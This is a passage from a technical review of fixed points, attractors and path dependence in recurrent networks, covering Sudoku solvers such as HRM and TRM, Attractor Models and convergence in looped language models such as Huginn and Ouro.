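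For z = 0.5z + x, J is 0.5 and ∂F/∂x is 1, so the sensitivity is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 moves the fixed point from 2 to 2.2.

The path gives the same number. Each update halves the state and adds x.

| Updates | State from 0 | State from 10 | What is left of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
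| 10 | 1.998 | 2.008 | 0.010 |

The latest injection of the input contributes 1 to the state, the one before it 0.5, the one before that 0.25, and the total approaches 2. The same holds in general if every eigenvalue of J has modulus below 1, because then

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

and the term Jᵏ ∂F/∂x is the effect of the injection made k updates before the end. This is the formula for a word's contribution in the text networks, applied to a text in which the same word arrives every time. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian early in the path differs from J, but under contraction those early contributions have faded by the end. Movahedi and colleagues show that the error from keeping only the last k terms shrinks at least as fast as σᵏ, where σ (which must be below 1) is the most by which J can stretch any disturbance. In the example, the last three injections already account for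 1.75 of the 2.

The largest step in the path contributes least to the final state. Starting from 0, the first update moves the state halfway to 2, further than any later update. After ten updates, however, the first injection accounts for only 0.002 of the final state, while the tenth accounts for 1, even though the state moved by only 0.002 at that step. The direction of the path doesn't indicate the answer either, since the state rises to 2 from one start and falls to 2 from the other.

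The two accounts differ at an unstable fixed point. For z = 3z + x, the formula gives dz/dx = 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5, so a larger input lowers the fixed point even though every update adds the input. The sum along the path would be 1 + 3 + 9 + …, which grows without limit. The formula correctly describes the fixed point, but repeated updates do not lead there from any other state.

### Does the start matter in a trained network?

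Some networks are designed to reach the same fixed point from every start. Their update rule is a *contraction*, as in the first section's one-unit network, where each update at least halved the distance between any two states. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of updates needed depends on the strength of the contraction and the difficulty of the input. The monotone DEQ, which *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) describes, also has exactly one fixed point. Most DEQs have no such guarantee, and training could leave them with several fixed points for one input. The start would then help determine the answer. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026), which studies puzzle solvers, accordingly treats the answer as the attractor reached from a particular start.

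Anil and colleagues call a network *path independent* if, for a given input, it ends in the same behaviour from any starting state. To measure this, they run the network on each input twice, first from the usual starting state, often zero, and then from the fixed point of a different input. The *asymptotic alignment score* is the average cosine similarity between the two results. A score of 1 means that the results in each pair point in the same direction, though they could differ in length.

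The procedure closely resembles the intervention test. It replaces the state with the network's finished answer to another problem and checks whether the run recovers.

In some networks, the starting state affects the answer. Anil and colleagues trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. One network scored 0.32 and had an accuracy of 87 percent, while another scored 1.00 and had an accuracy of 100 percent. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for starting states that would make each network give wrong answers. The first network's score fell to 0.09 and its accuracy to zero, while the second network's results did not change with any starting state the search found. An explanation of the first network's answers therefore has to include the starting state, even though the network usually started from the same state for every maze.

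Path independence was also associated with better use of extra updates. In the prefix-sum task, a network reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Anil and colleagues trained many networks on 32-bit strings, varying the depth, learning rate and solver, and tested them on other lengths with far more updates than in training. Networks with high alignment scores were more accurate. The extra updates helped path-independent networks but made path-dependent ones worse, perhaps because a network trained to be right after a fixed number of updates may learn a path that passes through the right answer at that point without settling there.

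To test whether the link was causal, they retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the alignment scores and the accuracy, as did varying the number of updates at random. Penalising agreement between fixed points reached from different starts lowered both. Each change could also affect accuracy in other ways, but alignment and accuracy moved together in all three cases, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

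A network can be path-independent without reaching a fixed point. One maze network with a score of 0.99 ended in a repeating cycle under plain updates and in a different cycle under Broyden's method, with accuracies of 99.98 and 99.97 percent respectively, so the readout must discard nearly all of the difference between the cycles. A path-independent network does need input injection, because if the input appeared only in the starting state, a network that ended in the same place from every start would give the same answer to every input.

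The path still matters somewhat when the run stops early. Until paths from different starts merge, the output depends on how far the state has come, so the path can explain why a network fails on a large maze after a few updates but succeeds after more. Comparing several paths can also provide evidence about correctness that no single path provides. On the prefix-sum task, answers were much more likely to be correct when different starts led to the same fixed point. Rerunning the network from another start can therefore flag a doubtful output even when the correct answer is unknown.

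### A language model that can run without its solver

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, introduced *Attractor Models* in May 2026, partly in response to evidence that looped language models usually converge. An Attractor Model has two parts. The *backbone*, an ordinary transformer, reads the text and produces a proposal y₀, which the model could already convert into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). A smaller *attractor module*, T, then refines the proposal by solving

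y\* = T(y\*, y₀)

The solver starts at the proposal, y₀, and uses Anderson's method until the state almost stops changing or the solver reaches its step limit. The model converts y\* into probabilities the same way it would convert y₀. The proposal is also the injected input, so the model combines the two designs from the first section. The largest version has 770 million parameters, and 35 of its 37 layers belong to the backbone.

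The proposal y₀ matters both as the starting state and as an input at every step. In experiments with 60-million-parameter models, 99.7 percent of tokens converged when y₀ entered at every step, but only 12.4 percent did when it served only as the starting state. When the solver started from zero, 71.3 percent converged, and perplexity rose from 34.05 to 43.87. Each variant was a separately trained model, so this last result does not show that the trained model is path dependent. Testing that would require changing the starting state in a single trained model while still injecting the same y₀.

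Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared their models with standard transformers and with Parcae, a looped language model that normally runs its loop about eight times. Lambada tests whether a model can predict a word from a long passage, and Core combines scores on a range of tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Validation perplexity | Lambada perplexity | Core score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 770M | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.42 |
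| Parcae | 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.07 |
| Attractor Model | 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.83 |
| Transformer | 1.3B | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.45 |

The paper's main claim is that the 770-million-parameter Attractor Model outperforms a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens. It does so on Lambada and Core but not on validation perplexity. Training took 25 to 31 percent less computation than training Parcae.

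A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 puzzles per task, solved 91.4 percent of very hard sudokus and 93.1 percent of hard mazes. These results are less secure, since Movahedi and colleagues reached 71.4 percent when they tried to reproduce the sudoku result.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's most important finding for explanation came from varying the number of solver steps in their trained language models. The Attractor Models performed best after one step and were at or close to that level with none, whereas Parcae kept improving until about eight loops. Without the solver, the smallest Attractor Model matched or beat a Parcae model of the same size running eight loops.

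The researchers call this *equilibrium internalization*. The training signal reaches the backbone through the fixed point, and the proposal and the fixed point belong to the same space, so training can move the proposal towards the state the solver would have found. They argue that if the backbone has more capacity than the attractor module, then in the best solution the backbone does the predicting and the fixed point coincides with the proposal. This argument describes an ideal optimum and doesn't prove that training reaches it, but it is consistent with the small effect of removing the solver.

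It is harder to tell how much of the backbone's strength comes from training with a solver. The paper describes the models as matched in parameters, but it lists 18 layers for the 770-million-parameter transformer and 37 for the Attractor Model, at the same width. A 35-layer backbone might beat an 18-layer transformer even without an attractor. Training the same backbone on its own would separate the effect of depth from the effect of training with a solver.

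### When the answer is the same without the path

If the model's next token is "Paris" with or without the solver, the path from y₀ to y\* made no difference to that choice. The path may accurately record the state approaching a stable point, and a plot of it would look like a decision being made, but the backbone had already produced the answer. The backbone's layers run once, in order, so the explanation for the answer lies in a feedforward computation with no attractor. The convolutional network in the third section's photograph classifier may also have produced its answer before the settling began. For the model here, the researchers tested this possibility by removing the settling and measuring the loss.

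However, they measured it on average. Perplexity and benchmark scores combine many predictions, so a small average change could come from a large change for a few tokens, or from gains and losses that cancel. Comparing the most likely token with and without the solver at each position would show where the refinement changed the answer. The solver's steps may be worth examining at those positions. Even there, the fixed point and its sensitivity to y₀ might explain the change just as well as the steps do, because another solver could reach the same y\* by a different route.

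The attractor module can also matter without moving the state. If it had a different fixed point, the solver would move a good proposal away from the right answer, so the full model outputs "Paris" partly because the module leaves the proposal unchanged. This is a fact about T near y₀, and applying T once is enough to establish it.

Even given this finding, if training through the fixed point improved the backbone, the solver helps explain why the model generally makes good proposals. It doesn't explain why the model made this proposal for this text, much as a teacher's method may explain why a pupil can do long division but not why the answer to a particular problem is 17.

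The result also covers only models with a strong backbone. Parcae starts its loop from an uninformative state and performs worse with fewer iterations, so its updates do affect its output. The puzzle-solving version of the Attractor Model has no backbone. Its solver starts from a learned state in the first round and from the previous round's result in each later round, so removing the solver would leave no ready-made answer.

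## Does a puzzle-solving network reason its way to its answer?

Experiments with Sudoku confirm that the updates matter in a puzzle solver without a backbone. *Equilibrium Reasoners* compares several networks on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. A feedforward network with 42 different blocks of layers solved 93.8 percent of its training puzzles but only 2.6 percent of new ones. A network that applied the same two blocks 21 times, with about a twentieth of the parameters, solved 32.6 percent of the new ones. With better training, such networks have since solved more than 90 percent.

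A person who solves a Sudoku can usually give a reason for each digit, for example that every other digit already appears in the same row, column or box. Researchers disagree about whether anything similar happens as these networks move towards a stable state, or whether they merely settle on the first stable grid they reach.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Much of the debate concerns the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues published in 2025. It has 27 million parameters and turns an 81-cell puzzle into a filled grid without writing out any steps in words. Separate small transformers update the high-level and low-level parts of its state. The low-level part changes twice for every change in the high-level part, and two rounds of this make up one *segment*. The network receives the puzzle again in every segment, which is a form of input injection. After each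 segment, the readout can turn the high-level part into a complete grid, and another layer determines whether to stop. The usual limit is 16 segments. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, treat a whole segment as a single update of the state.

HRM's designers trained it with *deep supervision*, which compares the grid with the solution after every segment rather than only at the end. Tracing each error back through all earlier segments would take a lot of computation, so they used a *one-step gradient*, which adjusts the weights as though the incoming state did not depend on them.

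The justification for the one-step gradient assumes that the network's state is at a fixed point when the puzzle is solved. The sensitivity formula from the last section then holds with the weights in place of the input, but the one-step gradient omits the formula's factor (I − J)⁻¹. This omission matters little if J is close to zero, so the justification requires the state to settle very quickly as well as to remain at the fixed point.

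After training on 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them, HRM solved 55 percent of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 solved none.

### Solved puzzles that come undone

Ren and Liu first checked the fixed-point assumption. When HRM solved a test puzzle from Sudoku-Extreme, later segments did not change the answer. They then made very easy puzzles by blanking one row or one cell of a finished grid. On these, HRM stayed with the correct answer only about 75 percent of the time. Sometimes it found the solution in the first segments and then overwrote it. In rarer cases its grid was wrong throughout, even with only one empty cell. This can happen because the network produces all 81 cells afresh, and nothing forces it to copy the given digits.

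Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failures on easy puzzles to its training. HRM trained only on extremely hard puzzles, and the one-step gradient trained every segment to solve them outright, so it got little training in leaving a nearly finished grid alone. Their remedy, *data mixing*, adds an easier copy of each training puzzle with some of the hidden digits revealed. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

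HRM's solutions to hard puzzles may still be stable despite these failures. With input injection, each puzzle gives the network a different update rule and therefore different attractors. The same finished grid can be stable when the network receives a hard puzzle and unstable when it receives an easy version of it. The assumption seems to hold for hard puzzles that HRM has solved and to fail for inputs unlike its training data, so a correct grid does not prove that the network's state has stopped changing.

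### A plateau, then a sudden drop

HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment when averaged over many puzzles. On a single puzzle, though, the error drops quickly at first, stays on a plateau for many segments and then, if the network succeeds, falls to zero almost at once.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose 16 puzzles each start with an error of 1, and in each segment one puzzle's error drops straight to 0. The average error then falls by the same amount in every segment, although no puzzle improves gradually.

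Rodrigues and Kang (2026) reached a different conclusion from Ren and Liu's. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, they describe HRM as refining a solution step by step. They found that the average number of wrong cells fell steadily over the 16 segments. Freezing the high-level part of the state near the start of the run lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing it from segment 4 lowered it by only 2.0 points. But these are also averages, and puzzles that jump to their solutions at different times would produce the same curves.

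Ren and Liu plotted the paths of single puzzles and sorted them into four types.

| Type | What the state does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments | Correct |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point, then jumps to the solution | Correct |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a fixed point | Wrong |

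They sorted the paths by eye, using only the two directions in which the state varies most, and do not report how many puzzles belong to each type. In a similar plot by Rodrigues and Kang, two directions accounted for 57 percent of the variation, so a good deal of movement would not show in the plot.

Rodrigues and Kang also measured how far the state moved in each segment for 200 puzzles, of which HRM solved 93. On the solved puzzles, the movement shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09. On the other 107, the state generally kept oscillating. They present this as a numerical counterpart to Ren and Liu's false attractors, but a state that keeps moving has not settled at an attractor. The unsolved puzzles as a group look more like trivial failures. Some may have settled on a wrong answer, but we can't tell how many from the combined figures.

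### Two attractors for one puzzle

The most direct evidence for false attractors comes from a puzzle on which HRM stayed at a wrong answer for several segments before it found the right one. Ren and Liu started the network from many points in a plane through the state space. It reached the correct answer in one or two segments when it started nearer to that answer, but when it started nearer to the wrong one, it moved there and stayed for many segments, sometimes permanently. A clear line separated the two regions. Ren and Liu report that the pattern is very common among non-trivial successes.

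"Attractor" may be too strong a word for the wrong answer. HRM's updates involve no randomness, so its path can't leave a basin. If the state lingers at a wrong answer and then goes on to the solution, it was in the solution's basin all along, and the wrong answer was only a slow point, perhaps a saddle or a ghost like the one in the one-unit network. Only starts from which the state never escapes lie in a false attractor's basin. A wrong output can therefore mean either that the network started in such a basin or that its updates ended before it reached the solution.

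Longer runs can show whether a wrong answer is final or the network just hasn't finished. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller successor to HRM that updates both parts of its state with a single two-layer network. Two versions of TRM ran on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved at some point during the run rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent in one version and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent in the other, so more than two-thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs. HRM may behave differently, but a wrong answer after 16 segments is weak evidence that its state would stay there.

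Ren and Liu also asked what might make a wrong answer hard to leave. They counted broken rules by adding up the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box, so a legal grid scores zero. In the plane they had mapped, the count had a shallow minimum at the false attractor. Along the straight line from there to the correct answer, it rose slightly and then fell to zero.

Swapping two digits in the same row and box of a solved grid creates such a minimum. The row and the box still contain every digit once, but each of the two columns now has a duplicate, so the count is 2. Changing one of the two cells back removes the duplicate from its column but creates one in the row and one in the box, which raises the count to 3. Every other change to a single cell also raises the count. A method that changed one cell at a time and never accepted more broken rules would be stuck there, even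 though one swap would solve the puzzle.

Sudoku itself has near-solutions of this kind, so finding a network at one of them is weak evidence that the network works by reducing the number of broken rules. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that it does.

To look for signs that HRM uses information about broken rules, Rodrigues and Kang trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the state. The probes predicted with about 88 percent accuracy whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row, column or box. But removing the directions the probes relied on did no more damage than removing random directions. Rodrigues and Kang then broke the state down into a larger set of features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. The modifier directions in the fourth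 section's sentiment network, by contrast, passed this kind of test. Rodrigues and Kang call HRM's refinement "constraint-aware", but although the state contains information about broken rules, nobody has shown that the network uses it.

### Several attempts at the same puzzle

If HRM sometimes gets stuck, another attempt might succeed. Random changes to the state usually made the run unstable, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle or the weights instead. To vary the puzzle, they relabelled the digits, for example by swapping 3s and 7s, which leaves the logic of a Sudoku unchanged. They ran HRM on nine relabelled copies and translated the answers back. To vary the weights, they used ten *checkpoints*, versions of the network saved at different times in the second half of training. They discarded runs that failed to halt within the limit and took the most common answer among the rest.

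| Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme | Single run | Ten checkpoints | Relabelled copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 55.0% | 64.2% | 73.2% | 85.4% |
| With data mixing | 59.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 96.9% |

A solver that applied the rules of Sudoku would do equally well whatever the digits were called. HRM treats each digit as a separate symbol, and it often solves one version of a puzzle but fails on another, even though its training included relabelled puzzles. Relabelling alone raised accuracy by 18.2 points, so the outcome must have depended on the labels for at least that share of the puzzles.

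On 30 × 30 mazes, using ten checkpoints raised accuracy from 74.5 to 92.1 percent, while swapping the start and the goal raised it only to 76.7 percent. Ren and Liu also found false attractors in these mazes, though fewer. Some of these attractors may not be false, because, as *Equilibrium Reasoners* points out, most of the mazes have several shortest routes and the answer key contains only one. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM drew a valid route in more than 92 percent of mazes, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been as good as the official one.

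### Is this guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be guessing rather than reasoning. They mean that it accepts the first fixed point it reaches, whether or not it is the right answer, and has no strategy for searching further. They support this with the sudden drop in error, the many segments that seem to make no progress, and the benefit of repeated attempts. They can't mean that HRM picks answers at random, because it finds the right one for more than half of very hard puzzles, and there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to fill 50 empty cells with digits.

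A network can reach a solution suddenly without guessing. In the one-unit network with a ghost, someone who saw only the sign of the state would have seen a long plateau and then a sudden change. Yet the unit moved in the same direction at every update, and it had only one attractor, so there was nothing to guess. HRM's error is more informative than a sign, but it also measures only what the readout extracts. People who solve Sudokus also get stuck for a while, then fill in the remaining cells quickly once they find the key digit. To tell whether HRM makes hidden progress on its plateaus, one could look for a slow drift in the state that predicts when the jump will come.

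The benefit of repeated attempts is also ambiguous, because majority voting helps any method whose mistakes vary between attempts, including careful reasoning with occasional slips. Ren and Liu reply that the number of attempts matters less for deliberate reasoning, which is plausible but only a difference of degree. The dependence on labels is better evidence for their view, because it means something irrelevant to the puzzle's logic can determine the outcome.

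The non-trivial failures support them too. If the state settles at a grid that breaks the rules, the network evidently cannot reliably check a grid against them. This is compatible with Rodrigues and Kang's account, since a network can improve a grid step by step and still stop at a wrong one.

*Less is More* (2025), the paper that introduced TRM, shows that the high-level part of the network's state decodes to a Sudoku grid, while the low-level part doesn't decode to anything sensible. *Equilibrium Reasoners* follows TRM's intermediate grids through 32 steps on one puzzle. Every cell is filled from the start, and later steps change correct digits as well as wrong ones. One cell alternated between 2 and 6, with a single 3 in between, before the grid became consistent. The paper calls this "erase then retry". This doesn't look like a chain of deductions, in which each correct digit would stay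 in place, or like a single guess.

The network does not seem to work like an ordinary computer search either. The puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme have difficulty ratings based on how much a conventional program has to backtrack. The network solved some puzzles with the highest ratings and failed on some with lower ratings.

So "guessing" describes the network's lack of checking better than it describes the whole path. None of these studies shows that the network reasons, in the sense of having a reason for each digit, because none traces a particular digit to the clues that require it, as one could do for a flip in the eight-unit memory. Even if the path always led to the right answer, that would not show that the network had a reason for each digit.

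### Training the right answers to be attractors

*Equilibrium Reasoners* also finds that wrong attractors compete with right ones, but treats this as something training can change. It runs a TRM-style network from 512 random starts on 256 puzzles and describes four situations: a puzzle may have no correct attractor, correct and wrong attractors side by side, a correct attractor with a narrow basin, or a correct attractor with a basin broad enough to capture nearly every start. This classification is more useful for diagnosis than the four types of path because it predicts which remedy will work. New starts help when the right basin exists but is hard to hit, and longer runs help when the state is already in it, but neither helps when there is no correct attractor.

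To enlarge the basins of attraction that lead to correct solutions, the network was trained from random starting states with a little noise added to every update. At the usual 16 steps, this raised accuracy only from 84.8 to 86.4 percent on Sudoku-Extreme, but from 44.9 to 82.2 percent on mazes with a unique shortest route. Running the Sudoku network for 64 steps raised its accuracy to 93.0 percent, and combining this with 128 random starts raised it to 99.8 percent.

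Running the network from many starts can produce different answers, so one must be selected. The answer was taken from the run whose state had changed least over its last three steps. With an ordinary TRM, this could do worse than a majority vote, because a state can settle at a wrong answer.

If updates near a fixed point multiply distances by at most L, with L below 1, then a state that would move a distance r in the next update is within r/(1 − L) of the fixed point. For example, if r is 0.01 and L is 0.5, the state is at most 0.02 away. This bound shows how close the state is to a fixed point, but not whether that point is the solution. The rule worked after the new training because most of the remaining stable states were correct. An explanation of an output chosen this way has to include the selection, since the network may have produced other answers in the runs that the rule rejected.

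Movahedi and colleagues run their Fixed-Point Reasoning Model until its state settles, meaning that the relative change in the state falls below a tolerance. If the change stops shrinking, they increase the damping described in the last section. The model has 7 million parameters and solved 94.2 percent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. It ran longer on puzzles with more empty cells, and it tended to stop near the point where further updates no longer improved accuracy.

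It also has no division into high and low levels. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that TRM lost 15.5 points on Sudoku-Extreme when its designers merged the two states. But Rodrigues and Kang found that a recurrent transformer with a single state solved 51.4 percent of their test puzzles, slightly more than HRM. The two levels can help a particular network, but they don't seem necessary for solving puzzles this way.

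Stopping when the state settles removes one of the doubts about HRM, which was whether its output comes from a settled state. But the tolerance for counting a state as settled was fairly loose. In the comparisons of computing time it was 0.1, which allows the largest change in the state to be nearly a tenth of the largest entry. Nearly 6 percent of the answers were still wrong, so a settled state is not always a correct one.

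In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, training from random starting states made accuracy much less sensitive to the starting state. On Sudoku, one measure of this sensitivity fell from 3.58 to about 0.1 percentage points. When attractors are this reliable, the better explanation of an answer is that the completed grid is the dominant attractor for that puzzle, as with the path-independent networks of the last section. The path is most informative when the network is less reliable, because the network might then have settled on a different answer.

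### How the puzzle path does on the four tests

In the clearest intervention, Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level part of HRM's state with the corresponding part from a run on a different puzzle. Doing this at segment 4 lowered the share of correct cells by 60.6 points from 78.3 percent, even though the network had more than ten segments left and still received the original puzzle. The output moved towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the given digits. Setting this part of the state to zero did less harm. It lowered the share by 6.8 points at the first segment and 26.0 at the last, perhaps because the network has time to rebuild a state it loses early.

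The intervention test on Sudoku therefore supports the account that the high-level part of the state holds the developing answer. It also shows that HRM is far from path independent. On mazes the account needs changing, because it was mainly the low-level part that carried the unfinished route from one puzzle to another. The stronger claim that HRM uses its record of broken rules to correct the grid has not passed an intervention test, since removing that record made no special difference.

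Ren and Liu's map passes the rival test for the puzzle they examined, because it identifies the competing answer and shows roughly where the boundary lies. But it covers only one plane in a space of many thousands of dimensions, and a much smaller push in another direction might also change the outcome.

The path adds information that the final answer lacks. It separates quick successes from delayed ones, though both end at correct grids. It can also indicate whether an answer is right. Krishna and colleagues found that the state's movement dropped sharply after the first exact solution. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* cites work by Dillon, who ran several solvers on each puzzle and took the answer of the first to halt, which was correct for 97 percent of Sudoku-Extreme. A signal like this would be more valuable on tasks where answers are hard to check, since a Sudoku grid can be checked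 against the rules. But the signal does not always carry over to other tasks. In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026) disturbed the path at random and used the network's own halting layer to favour the more promising versions. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 85.9 to 98.0 percent without retraining, but the halting layer was a poor guide on hard mazes.

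HRM does worst on repeatability, because relabelling the digits can change whether it solves an equivalent puzzle correctly. Solvers with built-in randomness can give different answers even to an identical puzzle. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) shows 50 runs of such a solver on one Sudoku, in which some reached the solution and others got stuck elsewhere. Training from random starts makes the outcome more repeatable when the start varies, but the sensitivity figures in *Equilibrium Reasoners* do not cover relabelled puzzles. Repeating the measurement with relabelled digits would show whether the network has learned the rules of Sudoku or only a more dependable way of reaching its answers.

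## What do looped language models settle to?

A looped language model applies the same block of layers to each token's state several times before it predicts the next token, much as a puzzle solver refines one grid until it is finished. Its designers hope that extra loops let the model work on a hard prediction without writing the steps out in words. If the state settles over these loops, we can ask what it settles to and whether its path there explains the prediction.

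Most of these models have three parts. The opening layers, or *prelude*, run once and encode the text. The repeated block then updates the state h, which consists of one list of numbers per token. Within the block, attention lets each token draw on the states of the tokens before it. Finally, the closing layers, or *coda*, turn the state into probabilities for the next token. With input injection, the update is

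h(r+1) = F(h(r), e)

where e is the encoded text and r counts the loops. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, starts the loop from random numbers, so the text reaches the state only through e. Ouro has neither prelude nor injection. Its starting state is the text itself, with each token converted into numbers, and after that the loop runs on its own. These are the two designs from the first section on a larger scale.

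### Three models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied Huginn, Ouro, a retrofitted Llama and Parcae. The retrofitted Llama's designers took an ordinary pretrained transformer and turned its middle layers into a loop. Parcae, a baseline for the Attractor Models, limits how much of the old state each loop carries over.

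| Model | Parameters | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Input injection | Usual loops in training | Does the state settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5B | 2, 4, 2 | Yes | 32 | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1B | 4, 6, 4 | Yes | 32 | Yes |
| Parcae | 770M | 6, 6, 6 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| Ouro | 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | No | 4 | No, it keeps drifting |

The researchers gave each model 256 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and ran the loop 128 times. In each loop, they measured how far each layer's output state was from its state in the final loop. For Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae, this distance fell quickly and stayed small. The distance must reach zero at loop 128 for any model, because that loop is compared with itself, so the evidence that a model settles is how early the distance falls.

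The size of each step would have been a worse measure, because Ouro's steps also became small, though its state never stopped moving away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on behave the same way. The hundredth step is only 0.01, but the total grows without limit.

Each problem came with its reference solution, so the results describe how the states settle while a model reads a worked answer. The states may settle differently when the model has to find the answer itself.

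### A separate fixed point after every layer

A loop of several layers has an odd property at rest. Write B₁, B₂ and so on up to Bₖ for the layers of the repeated block. The whole block has a fixed point X if

Bₖ(…B₂(B₁(X))…) = X

Let Y be the state after the first layer, so Y = B₁(X). Applying B₁ to both sides of the equation gives

B₁(Bₖ(…B₂(Y)…)) = Y

Y is therefore a fixed point of the loop that starts one layer later. The same reasoning applies to each layer, so every layer has its own fixed point, and these fixed points may differ.

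A looped model can settle into a repeating cycle of states, as a simple example with two layers and a single number shows. Suppose the first layer halves the number and adds 3, and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the successive values are 3, 1.5, 3.75, 1.875, 3.94 and 1.97. The value after the first layer approaches 4, and the value after the second approaches 2. Once the model has settled, the state is the same at the end of every loop, even though it still changes from layer to layer within the loop. Blayney and colleagues call this a *cyclic fixed point*. The cycling doesn't affect the output, because the coda always reads the state at the same point in the cycle.

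When a looped model's state stops changing from one loop to the next, its attention patterns must stop changing too. An attention pattern records how much each token draws on each earlier one, and a layer computes it from the current states using the same weights in every loop. Blayney and colleagues prove that the pattern changes between two loops by at most a constant times the change in the state. The constant is proportional to Bκ/√d, where B is an upper bound on the size of the states, κ measures the size of the attention weights and d is the number of dimensions in which the layer compares tokens.

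Stable attention patterns don't imply that a model's state has settled. Over Ouro's first eight loops, its attention patterns were very similar from one loop to the next, although its state was still drifting. The patterns changed noticeably only in later loops, well beyond the four it was trained on.

Once attention has settled, each layer does the same job in every loop. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and compared the profile across layers with that of a similar feedforward model. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. They attribute Huginn's negative correlation to the way it rescales its state. In the other three models, each further loop mostly repeats stages that a feedforward model goes through once, so a path of 32 loops is a poor candidate for a list of reasoning steps.

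### What input injection does

To separate the effect of the design from that of training, Blayney and colleagues ran untrained 12-layer models, using five sets of random weights for each design. The state settled only with input injection, and then under most ways of normalising it (rescaling its values to keep them in a standard range). Ouro's way of normalising was unstable even with injection.

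Part of the reason is visible if one splits the update into three terms:

h(r+1) = Ah(r) + Be + R

A is the matrix that carries the old state forward, B injects the encoded text, and R contains everything nonlinear, including attention. The *spectral radius* of A is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Without R, disturbances die away only when this radius is below 1. A model without injection passes the old state on unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and the radius is exactly 1. With injection, a learned matrix combines the old state with the text, and its usual random starting values put the radius below 1 in large models.

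Training did not undo this. The radius was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. Blayney and colleagues also give 0.24 for Huginn, but that figure can't explain why Huginn settles. They warn that the three-term equation doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the running state itself.

Even where the equation holds, a small radius is weak evidence that a model settles, because R also affects disturbances. The one-number rule x → 0.5x − 3 tanh(x) has a radius of 0.5, but it ends up alternating between about 1.9 and −1.9. The long runs are better evidence of settling.

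Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models that differed only in the size of A, which they replaced with a single number. The models trained on at most 16 loops. With A set to 0.25, perplexity stayed the same beyond 16 loops, but with A set to 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. This experiment links stability to the ability to use extra loops much more directly than a comparison of Huginn with Ouro could, since those two models differ in many other ways.

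Injection also keeps the input from being lost when the starting state no longer matters, as in the path-independent networks. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict well after five loops, but let the training signal reach back through only the last two. This encourages a model to reach a good prediction from whatever state it is in. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was about 22 with injection and over 1,000 without it, so the model without injection had hardly learned to predict text.

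### Orbits, drift and tokens that settle late

Even in models that generally settle, some tokens do not. Huginn's designers saw two kinds of exception. In an *orbit*, the state circles without coming to rest, and in a *slider*, it moves steadily in one direction.

Blayney and colleagues wrote a program to find such cases and ran it on the whole GSM8K test set. In Huginn, about 0.02 percent of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. Adding the long instruction Huginn's designers had used, which describes the model as a thoughtful assistant, raised this to 0.14 percent, and 2.8 percent of the problems then contained at least one such token. Meaningless padding of the same length raised it only to 0.05 percent, so the instruction's length wasn't the whole cause. In the retrofitted Llama, almost all tokens reached a fixed point.

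However, the program counts a token as settled if its state points within about 18 degrees of its final direction for 90 percent of the run, so even a state that kept moving in a small orbit would count. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and caution that the exact figures depend on them, though exceptions were rare under every setting they tried.

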